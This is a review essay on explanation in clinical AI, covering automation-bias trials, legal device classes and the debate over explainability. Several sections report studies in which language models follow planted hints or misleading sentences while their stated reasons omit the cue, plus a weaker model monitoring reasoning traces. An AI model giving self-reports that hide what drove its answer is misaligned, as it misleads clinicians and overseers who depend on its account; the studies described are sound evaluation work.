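Training does not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers planted clinically important errors in some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower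 on diagnostic reasoning.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists time pressure, tiredness and difficult cases among conditions that can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. The trial shows that fluent errors can mislead physicians who have learned about AI and are free to ignore its advice. It does not show whether the explanations made the errors more convincing, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses without explanations.

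Physicians can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of patient-care tasks found a modest improvement with GPT-4.

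*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of physicians in real clinics who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. It found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and a classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart. This is some reassuring evidence that the physicians were not just copying the chatbot's assessments. They may have judged its advice carefully or paid little attention to it, and the notes alone do not show which.

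### Telling a poor explanation from one that nobody understood

Studies of how explanations affect trust have had conflicting results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* concludes that explanations often make clinicians trust a system more without making them better at deciding when to trust it. It also cites studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept good advice or less likely to accept bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. In one of them, clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

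Part of the conflict may arise because researchers group different failures together. An explanation that does not help may have been unfaithful to the model, it may have been faithful but lacked information the doctor needed, or it may have contained everything she needed but she did not understand it. Sometimes the explanation is fine and the model is at fault. The radiologists who disliked the heat maps of prostate scans complained that the maps marked the wrong places, but if the classifier had relied on those places, the maps were accurate.

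To separate these possibilities, researchers should first test the explanation without doctors, using the deletion or elimination tests described earlier. If the explanation fails those tests, a study of doctors can measure how convincing it is, but not whether a faithful explanation would have helped them.

They should then ask whether someone who understood the explanation perfectly could answer the test questions. In the sepsis example, nobody could work out from the Shapley values alone what the score would be if lactate were normal, so a doctor who got this wrong had received a poor explanation for that purpose. The table of all four risks would have contained the answer, so a doctor who saw it and still got the question wrong would have failed to understand a good explanation.

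The experiment itself would need at least four groups of doctors, all of whom see the same cases and the same advice, including some wrong advice:

1. The first group sees only the advice.
2. The second also sees a faithful explanation.
3. The third sees an explanation that looks similar but contains no information about the model, such as a heat map from a network with random weights.
4. The fourth sees the faithful explanation after practising with it on other cases and learning which answers were right.

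The third group is like the placebo group in a drug trial. If the second and third groups do equally well, any benefit probably came from having something to look at, or from slowing down, rather than from the explanation's content. If the second group does badly and the fourth does well, the explanation was usable but people needed help to understand it. If the fourth group also does badly, the training may have been poor, so the researchers would have to check whether these doctors could answer direct questions about the explanation.

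Simpler designs can isolate the effect of an explanation, but they cannot show whether a failure was due to the explanation or the reader. In *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System* (2021), 17 ophthalmologists in Mexico first read 15 images unaided, then 30 more with the system's answer, which came with or without an explanation at random. Each doctor worked both with and without explanations, so differences in skill between doctors could not distort the comparison.

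All groups should do the same two tasks. One is to predict the system's output for altered cases, which tests how well the doctors understand the model. The other is to diagnose patients when the system's advice is sometimes wrong, which tests whether that understanding is useful. The doctors should also rate their own understanding before the tasks, so that the researchers can measure any overestimate.

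Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose doctors follow wrong advice 30% of the time without an explanation, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. The usual formula gives about 290 decisions on wrong advice in each group. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the 23 radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning each received four wrong diagnoses, or 92 decisions in total. The required number is higher in practice, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

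A single session also cannot show how years of using a system affect doctors. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust a system or lost their own skills. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, proposes testing clinicians later without AI, because help that improves a diagnosis now may leave them less able to make later diagnoses by themselves. If the AI had explained its advice, such a test could show whether the explanations had taught doctors something about medicine or had only made them better at working with that program.

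## Language models that state their own reasons

A sepsis score is only a number, so someone has to add an explanation. A language model usually gives reasons with its advice, and people can easily take those reasons as the explanation. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, for example, claims that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's process visible, so that clinicians can examine, understand and eventually trust its recommendations.

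A language model generates its reasons in the same way as its advice, by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the reasons report what produced the advice. In an early study of GPT-4, *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, researchers asked for diagnoses in several styles of medical reasoning and found similar accuracy in each. They suggested that GPT-4 might be writing up its diagnosis afterwards in the requested style.

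Reasoning that comes before the answer can influence it, because each new word depends on the words before it. Researchers have to test whether it does so in a particular case.

### Three things in one reply

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant what to prescribe for a woman with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. The assistant replies, "I recommend starting metformin, the usual first choice. I took her kidney function into account. Most people get used to the drug within a few weeks, so she needn't worry."

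"The usual first choice" is a medical justification. The doctor can check it against a guideline without knowing anything about the model, and it would be just as good if it came from a textbook.

The sentence about kidney function is a self-report. The doctor can look up the woman's kidney results but can't tell from them whether they affected the advice. To find out, somebody has to change the result in the prompt and run the model again. Metformin is unsafe for people with severely reduced kidney function, so if the assistant still recommends it when the prompt contains a very poor result, the self-report was misleading.

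The reassurance at the end is tailored to the reader, and it succeeds if it helps the woman take a drug that suits her. It can succeed even if the model's account of its own reasons is false, and it can also reassure her about the wrong drug.

Of the three, only the self-report is meant to explain the model's output. The justification answers the "why?" about the patient. A language model can easily supply that justification, but its account of its own steps may be wrong. MYCIN had the opposite problem, since it reported its own steps perfectly but could not justify its tetracycline rule.

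### A chatbot with beliefs and aims

Moser and Sariyar (2025), in *Explainable Versus Interpretable AI in Healthcare*, apply the terms explanation, interpretation and understanding to medical chatbots. Like Erasmus and colleagues, they treat interpretation as adapting an explanation to the people who need it, and understanding as a person's own achievement. They also accept that a full derivation of an output would not show a user which input features were decisive.

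Moser and Sariyar therefore turn to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several stances people can take towards a system. As Datteri (2023) summarizes them, the physical stance explains behaviour by the system's physical states, and the design stance explains it by what the system's parts are for. The intentional stance treats the system as rational and attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to it. Someone taking this stance towards a chatbot might say that it believes the patient has diabetes and wants to improve her health. Moser and Sariyar call these beliefs and desires "useful fictions", and they prefer the intentional stance because the details of next-word prediction do little to explain why a chatbot's replies are any good.

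A fiction of this kind is useful if it helps people predict what the system will do, but it does not describe how the system produced its output. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a forum post about explanations of AI systems, warns that people often make misleading claims when they leave their stance unstated. A patient told "It recommended fibre because it wants you to get better" could easily take this as an account of how the recommendation came about.

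Moser and Sariyar also suggest training chatbots to adopt the intentional stance. For Dennett, the observer takes this stance, so the chatbot would be interpreting the patient. Treating her as someone with beliefs and fears may help it write messages that suit her better, but she learns nothing more about the chatbot.

### The diabetes replies

Moser and Sariyar illustrate their levels with three invented replies to a patient who asks about managing diabetes:

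1. The first recommends changes to her diet, exercise and blood glucose checks on the basis of her symptoms, and adds that this agrees with the American Diabetes Association's guidelines.
2. The second mentions her fatigue and high blood sugar. It recommends more fibre and activity to stabilize her glucose and refers to "recent clinical studies".
3. The third acknowledges that diabetes can feel overwhelming. It then says that fibre keeps people full for longer, may reduce cravings for sugary snacks and works like "a speed bump for sugar".

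They concede that the first reply reveals nothing about the model's internal process. They present the second as an example of the missing account of how the model picks out the relevant symptoms and combines them with guidelines. But the second reply doesn't provide this either. It mentions two facts about the patient, yet a model that recommended fibre to everybody with diabetes could produce the same sentence. A better test would be to delete the fatigue from her message and compare the replies. The second reply is also harder to check than the first because it cites unnamed studies, which nobody can look up, instead of the association's guidelines.

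The third reply opens sympathetically, but it also makes claims about fullness, cravings and the slower release of sugar that the other replies don't. A patient who understands these claims could predict that whole fruit will raise her blood sugar more slowly than juice with the same amount of sugar. The speed bump metaphor could also mislead her, because she needs fast-acting sugar if her blood sugar falls dangerously low.

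Whether she understands the reply depends on what she can do after reading it, and Moser and Sariyar did not test the replies on patients. Researchers could give one group the third reply and another group the same facts without the sympathy and metaphor, then ask both groups to choose between foods and say what to do about low blood sugar. If both groups did equally well, the sympathy and metaphor would have made the reply more pleasant without improving understanding.

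Patients' impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three commercial models' replies to 30 real questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With so few raters, this is only a hint that a reply can be easier to understand at the expense of accuracy and completeness.

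### Kinds of reply and classes of device

Moser and Sariyar map their levels onto the European classes of medical devices. They place chatbots that give basic explanations and general information in class I, and those that interpret information for an individual in class II. Chatbots that give guidance in high-risk situations belong in class III. They give the example of a chatbot whose advice could lead a palliative patient with diabetes to adjust her insulin wrongly.

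Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, in the text reproduced by Lexaris, applies to software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". Such software is in class IIa by default, class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in somebody's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in somebody's health.

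Under this rule, the class of a piece of software does not depend on whether it explains, interprets or promotes understanding. The insulin chatbot belongs in a high class only because a wrong dose can kill. A program that displays an insulin dose without explanation could be in class III, while one that discusses fibre sensitively might stay in class IIa.

The mapping fits worst at the lowest level. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the current rule leaves virtually no medical device software in class I. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would change this. According to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, the class would depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the output carries in their care. General information would often carry less weight than personal advice, which would bring the rule somewhat closer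 to Moser and Sariyar's scheme, although the class would still not depend on what kind of explanation the patient receives.

### Changing a cue and reading the reasons

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasons by changing something in the prompt. If the answer changes too, they check whether the reasons mention what they changed. If the reasons don't mention it, they have left out something that affected the answer.

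Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this idea into a score. They took 30 questions about patients from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and had a second model remove one fact at a time. They collected 50 answers to each version. For every fact they then estimated two numbers:

effect = *D*(answers without the fact, answers with the fact)

mention rate = share of explanations that imply the fact mattered

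*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the model gives each answer as often in one version as in the other and grows as the answer frequencies become more different. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and mention rate. It is high if the explanations mostly mention the facts that influenced the answer.

In one question, the model had to choose the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused hospital meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Over all 30 questions, the faithfulness score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty ranges were too wide to rank the models (0.01 to 0.59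 for Claude), and all three are now old.

Afolabi and colleagues tested newer models with a cruder cue, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, and the wrong hints lowered their accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, while the other two models' almost never did.

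A model trained to follow instructions may treat such a hint as an instruction. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that take both images and text, criticizes earlier tests for not controlling for this. The criticism affects what the tests show about medical reasoning, but an explanation is still misleading if it presents the hinted answer as the result of clinical findings alone.

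Another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is less convincing. They asked each model to quote the part of the question behind every step of its reasoning, then hid one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer, which they took as a sign that the stated reasons were often not the real ones. But removing findings one at a time can miss some that matter, as in the earlier example of the sepsis program and the fever. They also write that hiding steps helped more often than it harmed, but they compared a percentage of the questions a model had first got right with a percentage of those it had got wrong. ChatGPT had got 92 right and only eight wrong, and hiding steps did it slightly more harm than good, lowering its overall accuracy by two points.

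*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026), the largest of these cue tests, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The added sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. Real systems can receive misleading text too, for instance when staff copy a wrong diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history.

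The study covered a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the larger open model gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI introduced in March 2026. The last two columns come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Reply did not mention the evidence | Reply did not mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek model | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
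| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the false evidence did, and the replies mentioned it less often. On the subset, 61% of the GPT-5.4 replies that didn't mention the assertion gave the asserted wrong answer. So about 53% of all GPT-5.4 replies on the subset gave that answer without mentioning the assertion, although a few would have given it even without the assertion.

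Reasoning models also write a longer working text, called a trace, before they reply. The two open models mentioned the misleading sentence in their traces in 81% to 98% of cases. Developers no longer treat written reasoning as a sufficient record of how a model reached its output.

The results also bear on the intentional stance. An unsupported assertion naming a wrong option raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing that option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only four when it was attributed to a patient. A patient who regards a chatbot as an adviser devoted to medical guidelines would expect it to reject such an assertion. The fiction that it defers to authority would be more useful for predicting its answers.

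### What an omission means

An explanation can be faithful without mentioning a cue that made no difference to the answer. Of the GPT-5.4 replies that left out the false evidence, only 2% gave the wrong answer it supported. In the other 98%, the model had not followed the false evidence, so there was little to report.

Reasoning that leaves out a cue the model followed is harder to judge. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 40 reasoning traces of this kind from the small DeepSeek model. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Only the trace could then push the model towards the wrong answer. When the removed sentence had given false evidence, the wrong answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the trace. When it had been a bare assertion, this happened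 about 72% of the way through.

These traces helped produce the wrong answers but did not mention what had prompted the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply that disputes the view in the paper's title, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The experiment partly supports that reply, since a doctor who read such a trace would see steps that mattered. However, she would not see the sentence that had misled the model, which she would need to correct. All 40 traces came from one small model, and the experiment did not compare them with traces from unaltered questions.

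Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, found less evidence that the written reasoning matters. They changed clinical details in questions and checked whether the reasoning reflected the change. In one question, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for a drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", the model's reasoning still discussed the acute illness and its answer stayed the same. Across 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases.

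Two clinicians checked 197 altered questions and thought the original answer was still defensible for nearly all of them, so the models' unchanged answers were mostly acceptable. It is more worrying that accuracy hardly changed in a separate test, where the researchers damaged the models' written reasoning and let them continue from there.

Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They don't claim that it always misdescribes what did drive the answer, which would make it unfaithful, and they allow that it may still help a reader. In the mountain sickness example, a doctor who sees the word "acute" in the reasoning can tell that it concerns a different illness from the one in her question. Most of the models were small and all the questions were multiple choice, so the percentage may not apply to larger models that write free text.

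### A justification in place of a faithful account

The doctor who asked about metformin could ignore the model's self-report, check the guideline and the woman's kidney results, and decide for herself. Her decision would then rest on the guideline and the patient, so it would not matter how the model had arrived at the suggestion. Doctors already treat a colleague's hunch this way when the colleague can point to good evidence for it. Moser and Sariyar want chatbots to link their recommendations to clinical trials, patient studies or disease mechanisms. This is the most useful part of their proposal, and it doesn't depend on the intentional stance.

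However, a recommendation can cite a genuine source and still be wrong for the patient. Suppose the woman's kidney function is severely reduced, and the assistant correctly quotes a guideline that names metformin as the usual first choice. A doctor who checked only the quotation would approve a dangerous prescription. A better reply would also list the facts about the patient that the recommendation depends on and the findings that would rule it out, so that the doctor could compare both lists with her record.

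A model that has followed a misleading cue may omit the decisive finding from the evidence it lists, so the doctor still needs to know what to look for. The evidence also has to be independent of the error. If the model supports a diagnosis by citing five progress notes that all copied it from a sixth, those five add no evidence beyond the sixth.

Some advice, such as forecasts of low blood pressure based on the arterial pressure wave, has no medical justification that a doctor could easily check. Having a language model add a plausible-sounding physiological explanation would make matters worse. Figures on how often the forecasts had been right for similar patients would help the doctor more.

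A hospital also needs to know how the assistant will handle new patients, and a good justification for one prescription cannot show that. The hospital can learn something about this by running its own cue tests, since these only require submitting prompts and reading the replies.

Catching misled answers during everyday use is harder. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a weaker model look for signs that something other than the clinical evidence had steered an answer. When it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, it caught 78% of the misled answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the normal ones. It caught at most 32% from any model's visible replies at the same rate of false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers were misled, reading the traces would catch 39 of them and reading the replies at most 16, with about 48 false alarms either way. The weaker model's instructions drew on the same data used to test it,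 so it might do worse on new cases. The companies that sell the most capable models withhold the full traces, so a hospital that uses one of them can check only the replies.

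## Whether clinical use requires explanation, interpretation or understanding

Hospitals have to decide whether doctors may use a system even when they cannot find out how it reached its advice. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend over the six years the publications span. Some of the disagreement is about medicine and ethics, and some arises because writers are asking for different things: an account of the output, a model that people can read, or a doctor who can tell when the system is wrong.

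### The supposed trade-off

One familiar argument seems to show that doctors cannot trust the most accurate systems:

1. The most accurate models are complex.
2. The more complex a model is, the less explainable it is.
3. Doctors should trust a model only if it is explainable.
4. Therefore, doctors should not trust the most accurate models.

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) accept in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that developers face a trade-off between performance and explainability, though they mention Rudin's view that the trade-off comes from poor modelling. *Explainable AI in radiology*, a white paper from the Italian society of radiologists, describes an "inherent tension" between the two.

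The conclusion follows only if "explainable" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and at least one premise fails under each of the likely meanings:

| "Explainable" means that | Premise that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can give a true account of the output | 2 | The derivation exists however many weights the model has |
| Somebody can make that account plainer | 2, for some models | A simple approximation may be good enough for a particular purpose |
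| A person can follow the model without a second model | 3, and sometimes 1 | Doctors reasonably trust laboratory tests that they cannot follow, and some readable models are as accurate as opaque ones |
| The doctor can predict and assess the outputs | 2 | Practice and error statistics can give her these abilities even if the model is complex |

Premise 3 is appealing mainly because of the last meaning, since a doctor who cannot notice a system's mistakes should be wary of following it. But the nurse who learned to predict the sepsis program's scores had never seen its formula. Doctors can similarly learn where an opaque classifier tends to fail.

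Blackman and Veerapen defend the trade-off with a mathematical argument. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so:

best accuracy of any explainable model ≤ best accuracy of any model

This is true, but it is equally true of any subset of models. The inequality allows a gap of zero, and it compares the best models that anybody could build, whereas a hospital has to choose from those that exist. Blackman and Veerapen also accept the point made by Erasmus and colleagues that even the most complex program has a complete description. If that is enough to make a model explainable, then every model is explainable and the gap is exactly zero. A gap is possible only because Blackman and Veerapen's definition also requires that people can understand the system.

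### Validation and the comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex London rejected premise 3 in 2019, arguing that doctors often cannot explain why their treatments work either (reported in Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022, *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). Sailors ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy long before anybody knew why it helped. Doctors routinely used general anaesthesia for many years without knowing exactly how it makes people unconscious (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022, *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*). London concluded that regulators should restrict machine learning to specific tasks for which tests have confirmed its accuracy and reliability.

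*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) quotes a similar conclusion from Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021). They think that unless explanation methods improve substantially, doctors should treat these systems as black boxes and rely on their experimentally confirmed performance.

The comparison with drugs is useful, but someone who does not know how aspirin works lacks an explanation of what happens in the body, while someone who does not know why a network produced a score lacks an explanation of the software. Pierce and colleagues cite a further difference, which is that aspirin works the same way every year while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A trial of a program may therefore not apply to next year's version. This is a reason to repeat the validation after an update, and it applies equally to programs that are fully readable.

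Besides knowing that aspirin works, doctors know that it can cause bleeding and who should not take it. A responsible user of an AI system needs similar knowledge. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues describe a program that could distinguish melanomas from harmless moles very well, but only in good-quality photographs. A doctor who knows this can disregard a result from a blurred photograph, and following the program's mathematics would not change her decision. London's position therefore requires users to understand the system's limits, but not to have an account of each output.

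Users must also know what a model's output refers to. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. The review found 44 different definitions of the condition. Even developers who claim to use the same standard definition interpret it differently. Suppose a patient passes 0.4 ml of urine per kilogram of body weight in each of eleven hours and 0.6 ml per kilogram in the twelfth. He has kidney injury if the definition applies to the 12-hour total, because his 5 ml per kilogram is below the limit of 6 ml, but not if he must pass less than 0.5 ml per kilogram in every hour. Even if a study reported that a model predicts kidney injury with 90% accuracy, a doctor who assumed the wrong reading would misjudge what an alert meant for her patient. Pierce and colleagues call this kind of clarity "semantic transparency" and regard it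 as non-negotiable.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argued that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output, even if nobody can follow how it works, but does not by itself justify acting on that output. A program may correctly predict that a frail patient will probably die without an operation, but the patient may still prefer not to have one.

### What patients need to know

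Amann and colleagues consider explainability necessary for clinical decision support, partly because of informed consent. They argue that a doctor can explain the principles and risks of an MRI scan to a patient, but not those of an opaque system. They then say she should at least be able to explain what the system takes as input, what it produces, and how it learned from examples, but a doctor can explain all of this about an opaque network.

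The same is true of a proposal by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, which Gerdes discusses. They want patients to have enough information to contest an AI diagnosis. The information should cover the health data behind the diagnosis, the risk of bias, the system's accuracy and its role in the decision. Most of this is about the system as a whole, so a hospital could provide it without explaining how the system reached one patient's result.

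Blackman and Veerapen argue that informed consent has never required much explanation. Doctors often diagnose idiopathic conditions (those with no known cause), and patients can still consent to treatment. By one estimate, as many as two in three patients have a symptom for which they receive no biomedical explanation. But a doctor who cannot name the cause of a disease can usually describe how she reached the diagnosis, for example by ruling out the alternatives. She cannot do this when the diagnosis comes from an opaque system. The comparison with idiopathic conditions therefore shows that patients can consent without knowing why they are ill, but not that they can consent without knowing the grounds for the diagnosis.

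Amann and colleagues also worry that a system's design may not reflect a patient's priorities. A system designed to maximize survival may recommend a harsh treatment to a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. They argue that she needs to know which variables matter inside the system. A plain statement of what the system was built to achieve would probably help her more, since a list headed by age and tumour size would not show that the system leaves out pain.

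One concern about liability is that doctors will follow an opaque system's advice just to protect themselves. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor is at fault only if she reached her decision in an unreasonable way. They add that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and that doctors use judgment in applying these too. On either view, the doctor must be able to give reasons for her own decision, which is different from explaining the software.

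Gerdes thinks that patients and doctors need post hoc explanations as well as validation, at least when the stakes are high. She contrasts two cases. In the first, an opaque program at a Danish hospital checks patients' knees for osteoarthritis and decides who gets an MRI scan straight away. Gerdes thinks that the radiologist and the patient don't need an explanation of the individual result, as long as they know that the program follows the national guidelines and is certified and monitored. The radiologist still has to notice exceptions, such as a patient with osteoarthritis who has also broken a leg and needs the scan anyway.

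The other case comes from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. A validated but opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Gerdes argues that without a post hoc explanation, her doctor cannot responsibly discuss the decision with her, and she cannot give informed consent.

The high stakes are a good reason to give her more information, but a post hoc explanation may be the wrong kind. Suppose the screen shows her age and a gene mutation as the main factors. She still does not know how likely the cancer is to return after each possible treatment, or how good the evidence is, and she needs both to choose. Gerdes also accepts that a post hoc model only partly matches the original, which is a serious weakness when the operation is irreversible. The explanation would be most useful if it exposed a mistake, for example by listing a mutation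 she does not have.

### Today's patient and later ones

Pierce and colleagues think both sides are partly right because each side has different patients in mind. A doctor treating a patient today is justified in using the most accurate tool available, even if nobody knows why it works. Researchers still need to find causes for the sake of future patients, because a system that relies only on associations may fail when circumstances change.

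Their examples show why doctors need both trials and causal knowledge. Dopamine increases urine flow, so doctors used to give it to prevent acute kidney injury. The reasoning was plausible, but randomized trials linked the drug to more kidney injury and more deaths. An association can also mislead people who have no causal model. Patients with sepsis who develop kidney injury often die, but a drug that prevented the kidney injury might save few of them if sepsis also kills in other ways.

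Future patients need explanations of disease. A perfect account of a kidney-injury model would show which inputs raised the score, but researchers would still have to find out whether any of those inputs damages the kidneys. Pierce and colleagues obscure this by describing accuracy as a kind of "explanation" that justifies accepting advice. Accuracy is a good reason to rely on advice, but it does not show how the model produced it.

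They also concede that a system's accuracy justifies using it for a group of patients but cannot show when it is wrong about one of them. Research meant to help later patients will not solve this problem in time for the patient being treated now.

### Asking for reasons instead

In *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024) argue that doctors who consult diagnostic AI typically want justification more than understanding. A doctor who suspects a mistake, for instance, might ask the system to defend its diagnosis. In their example, a 32-year-old woman with cerebral palsy has a high fever, a dry cough and dark urine. The system diagnoses autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, together with a respiratory infection. When the doctor asks why it could not be acute leukaemia, the system answers that leukaemia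 would not explain the absence of immature blood cells called blasts, or the presence of a particular antibody.

If the doctor's main aim were to understand the system's reasoning, she would also ask about other patients. She might ask whether the diagnosis would change if the woman had once been addicted to drugs, but the answer would not help this woman, who never was. Bodlović and colleagues admit that some what-if questions help. For example, to rule out leukaemia, the doctor has to know what the blood test would have shown if the woman had it. In their view, understanding is welcome when it contributes to an accurate diagnosis, but it is not the purpose of the conversation.

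This is persuasive for a single diagnosis. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues mention interviews in which doctors wanted richer explanations when a prediction conflicted with their own judgment, which is when they would most need reasons. The argument is less persuasive when a doctor will use the same system every day for a year, because she cannot tell from one good justification whether the system would produce an equally convincing one for a wrong diagnosis, as a language model might. Many systems also produce only a number, so a doctor cannot have such a conversation with them.

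### Krishnan's objection

Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. She thinks the debate is about the wrong problem, because people who focus on the lack of interpretability overlook other ways of getting what they want. For example, the auditor who compares the sepsis program's missed cases in men and women does not need to know how the program works.

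Amann and colleagues describe a case that is a good test of this view. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built a model that identified high-risk patients from X-rays. The model did very well there but much worse elsewhere, because it had learned to recognize the X-ray machine that the hospital used for high-risk patients in intensive care. Amann and colleagues argue that explainability methods let developers find such errors before clinical testing begins.

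A test at another hospital was enough to expose the failure, as Krishnan could point out, but it might have missed the failure if that hospital had also used a special machine for its sickest patients. Poor results elsewhere also show that something is wrong without showing what to repair. The team that rejected the neural networks for pneumonia had a harder problem, because nobody can count errors of a kind that nobody has thought of. Looking inside a model is one of the few ways to search for them. Krishnan is right that interpretability is a means to an end, but sometimes people discover what they should have tested only by examining the model.

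### A correct alert that the doctor doubts

Suppose a man whose blood pressure has been low for years arrives in the emergency department after a seizure, with high lactate. The simple sepsis program from earlier estimates his risk at 0.45 and issues an alert. His doctor disagrees, because a seizure can raise lactate and his blood pressure is normal for him. He does have sepsis, and the infection set off his seizure, but the doctor does not know this yet.

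On London's view, she should give the alert as much weight as its record deserves. The difficulty is choosing the right record. Suppose the hospital has studied 1,000 alerts with this score and asked the doctors for their opinion before they saw each one:

| Doctor's opinion before the alert | Alerts | Patients with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected sepsis | 500 | 390 | 78% |
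| Did not suspect sepsis | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |

The program's risk estimate of 45% is right on average, but when the doctor disagrees with the alert, the risk is 12%. A validation study that reported only the overall result would lead her to trust the alert too much. She should still investigate, because the disease can kill within days and a 12% risk is too high to ignore.

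Amann and colleagues would have her check whether the factors behind the alert make clinical sense. The factors are raised lactate and low blood pressure, and she has a harmless explanation for each. The account is completely faithful to the program, and it makes her more confident that the alert is wrong. This would help her in most cases where she and the program disagree, but with this man it could lead her to dismiss a correct alert.

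Gerdes would want the doctor to discuss the alert with the patient, using an explanation he can follow. If he is awake, he might mention that he has been shivering for two days, which the doctor didn't know and the program's data didn't include.

On Bodlović and colleagues' account, the doctor would ask why she should suspect sepsis rather than the effects of the seizure alone. She cannot get the answer from this program, because it uses only two findings, but she can look for it herself by measuring the lactate again. Lactate usually falls within an hour or two after a seizure, so a result that stayed high would count against the seizure alone as the explanation.

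Pierce and colleagues would add that somebody should record the case so researchers can study how seizures affect the score. Krishnan would advise the hospital, rather than the doctor, to compare bare alerts, alerts with reasons, and alerts that automatically order a second lactate test, and to keep whichever leads to the fewest missed cases without too many unnecessary treatments.

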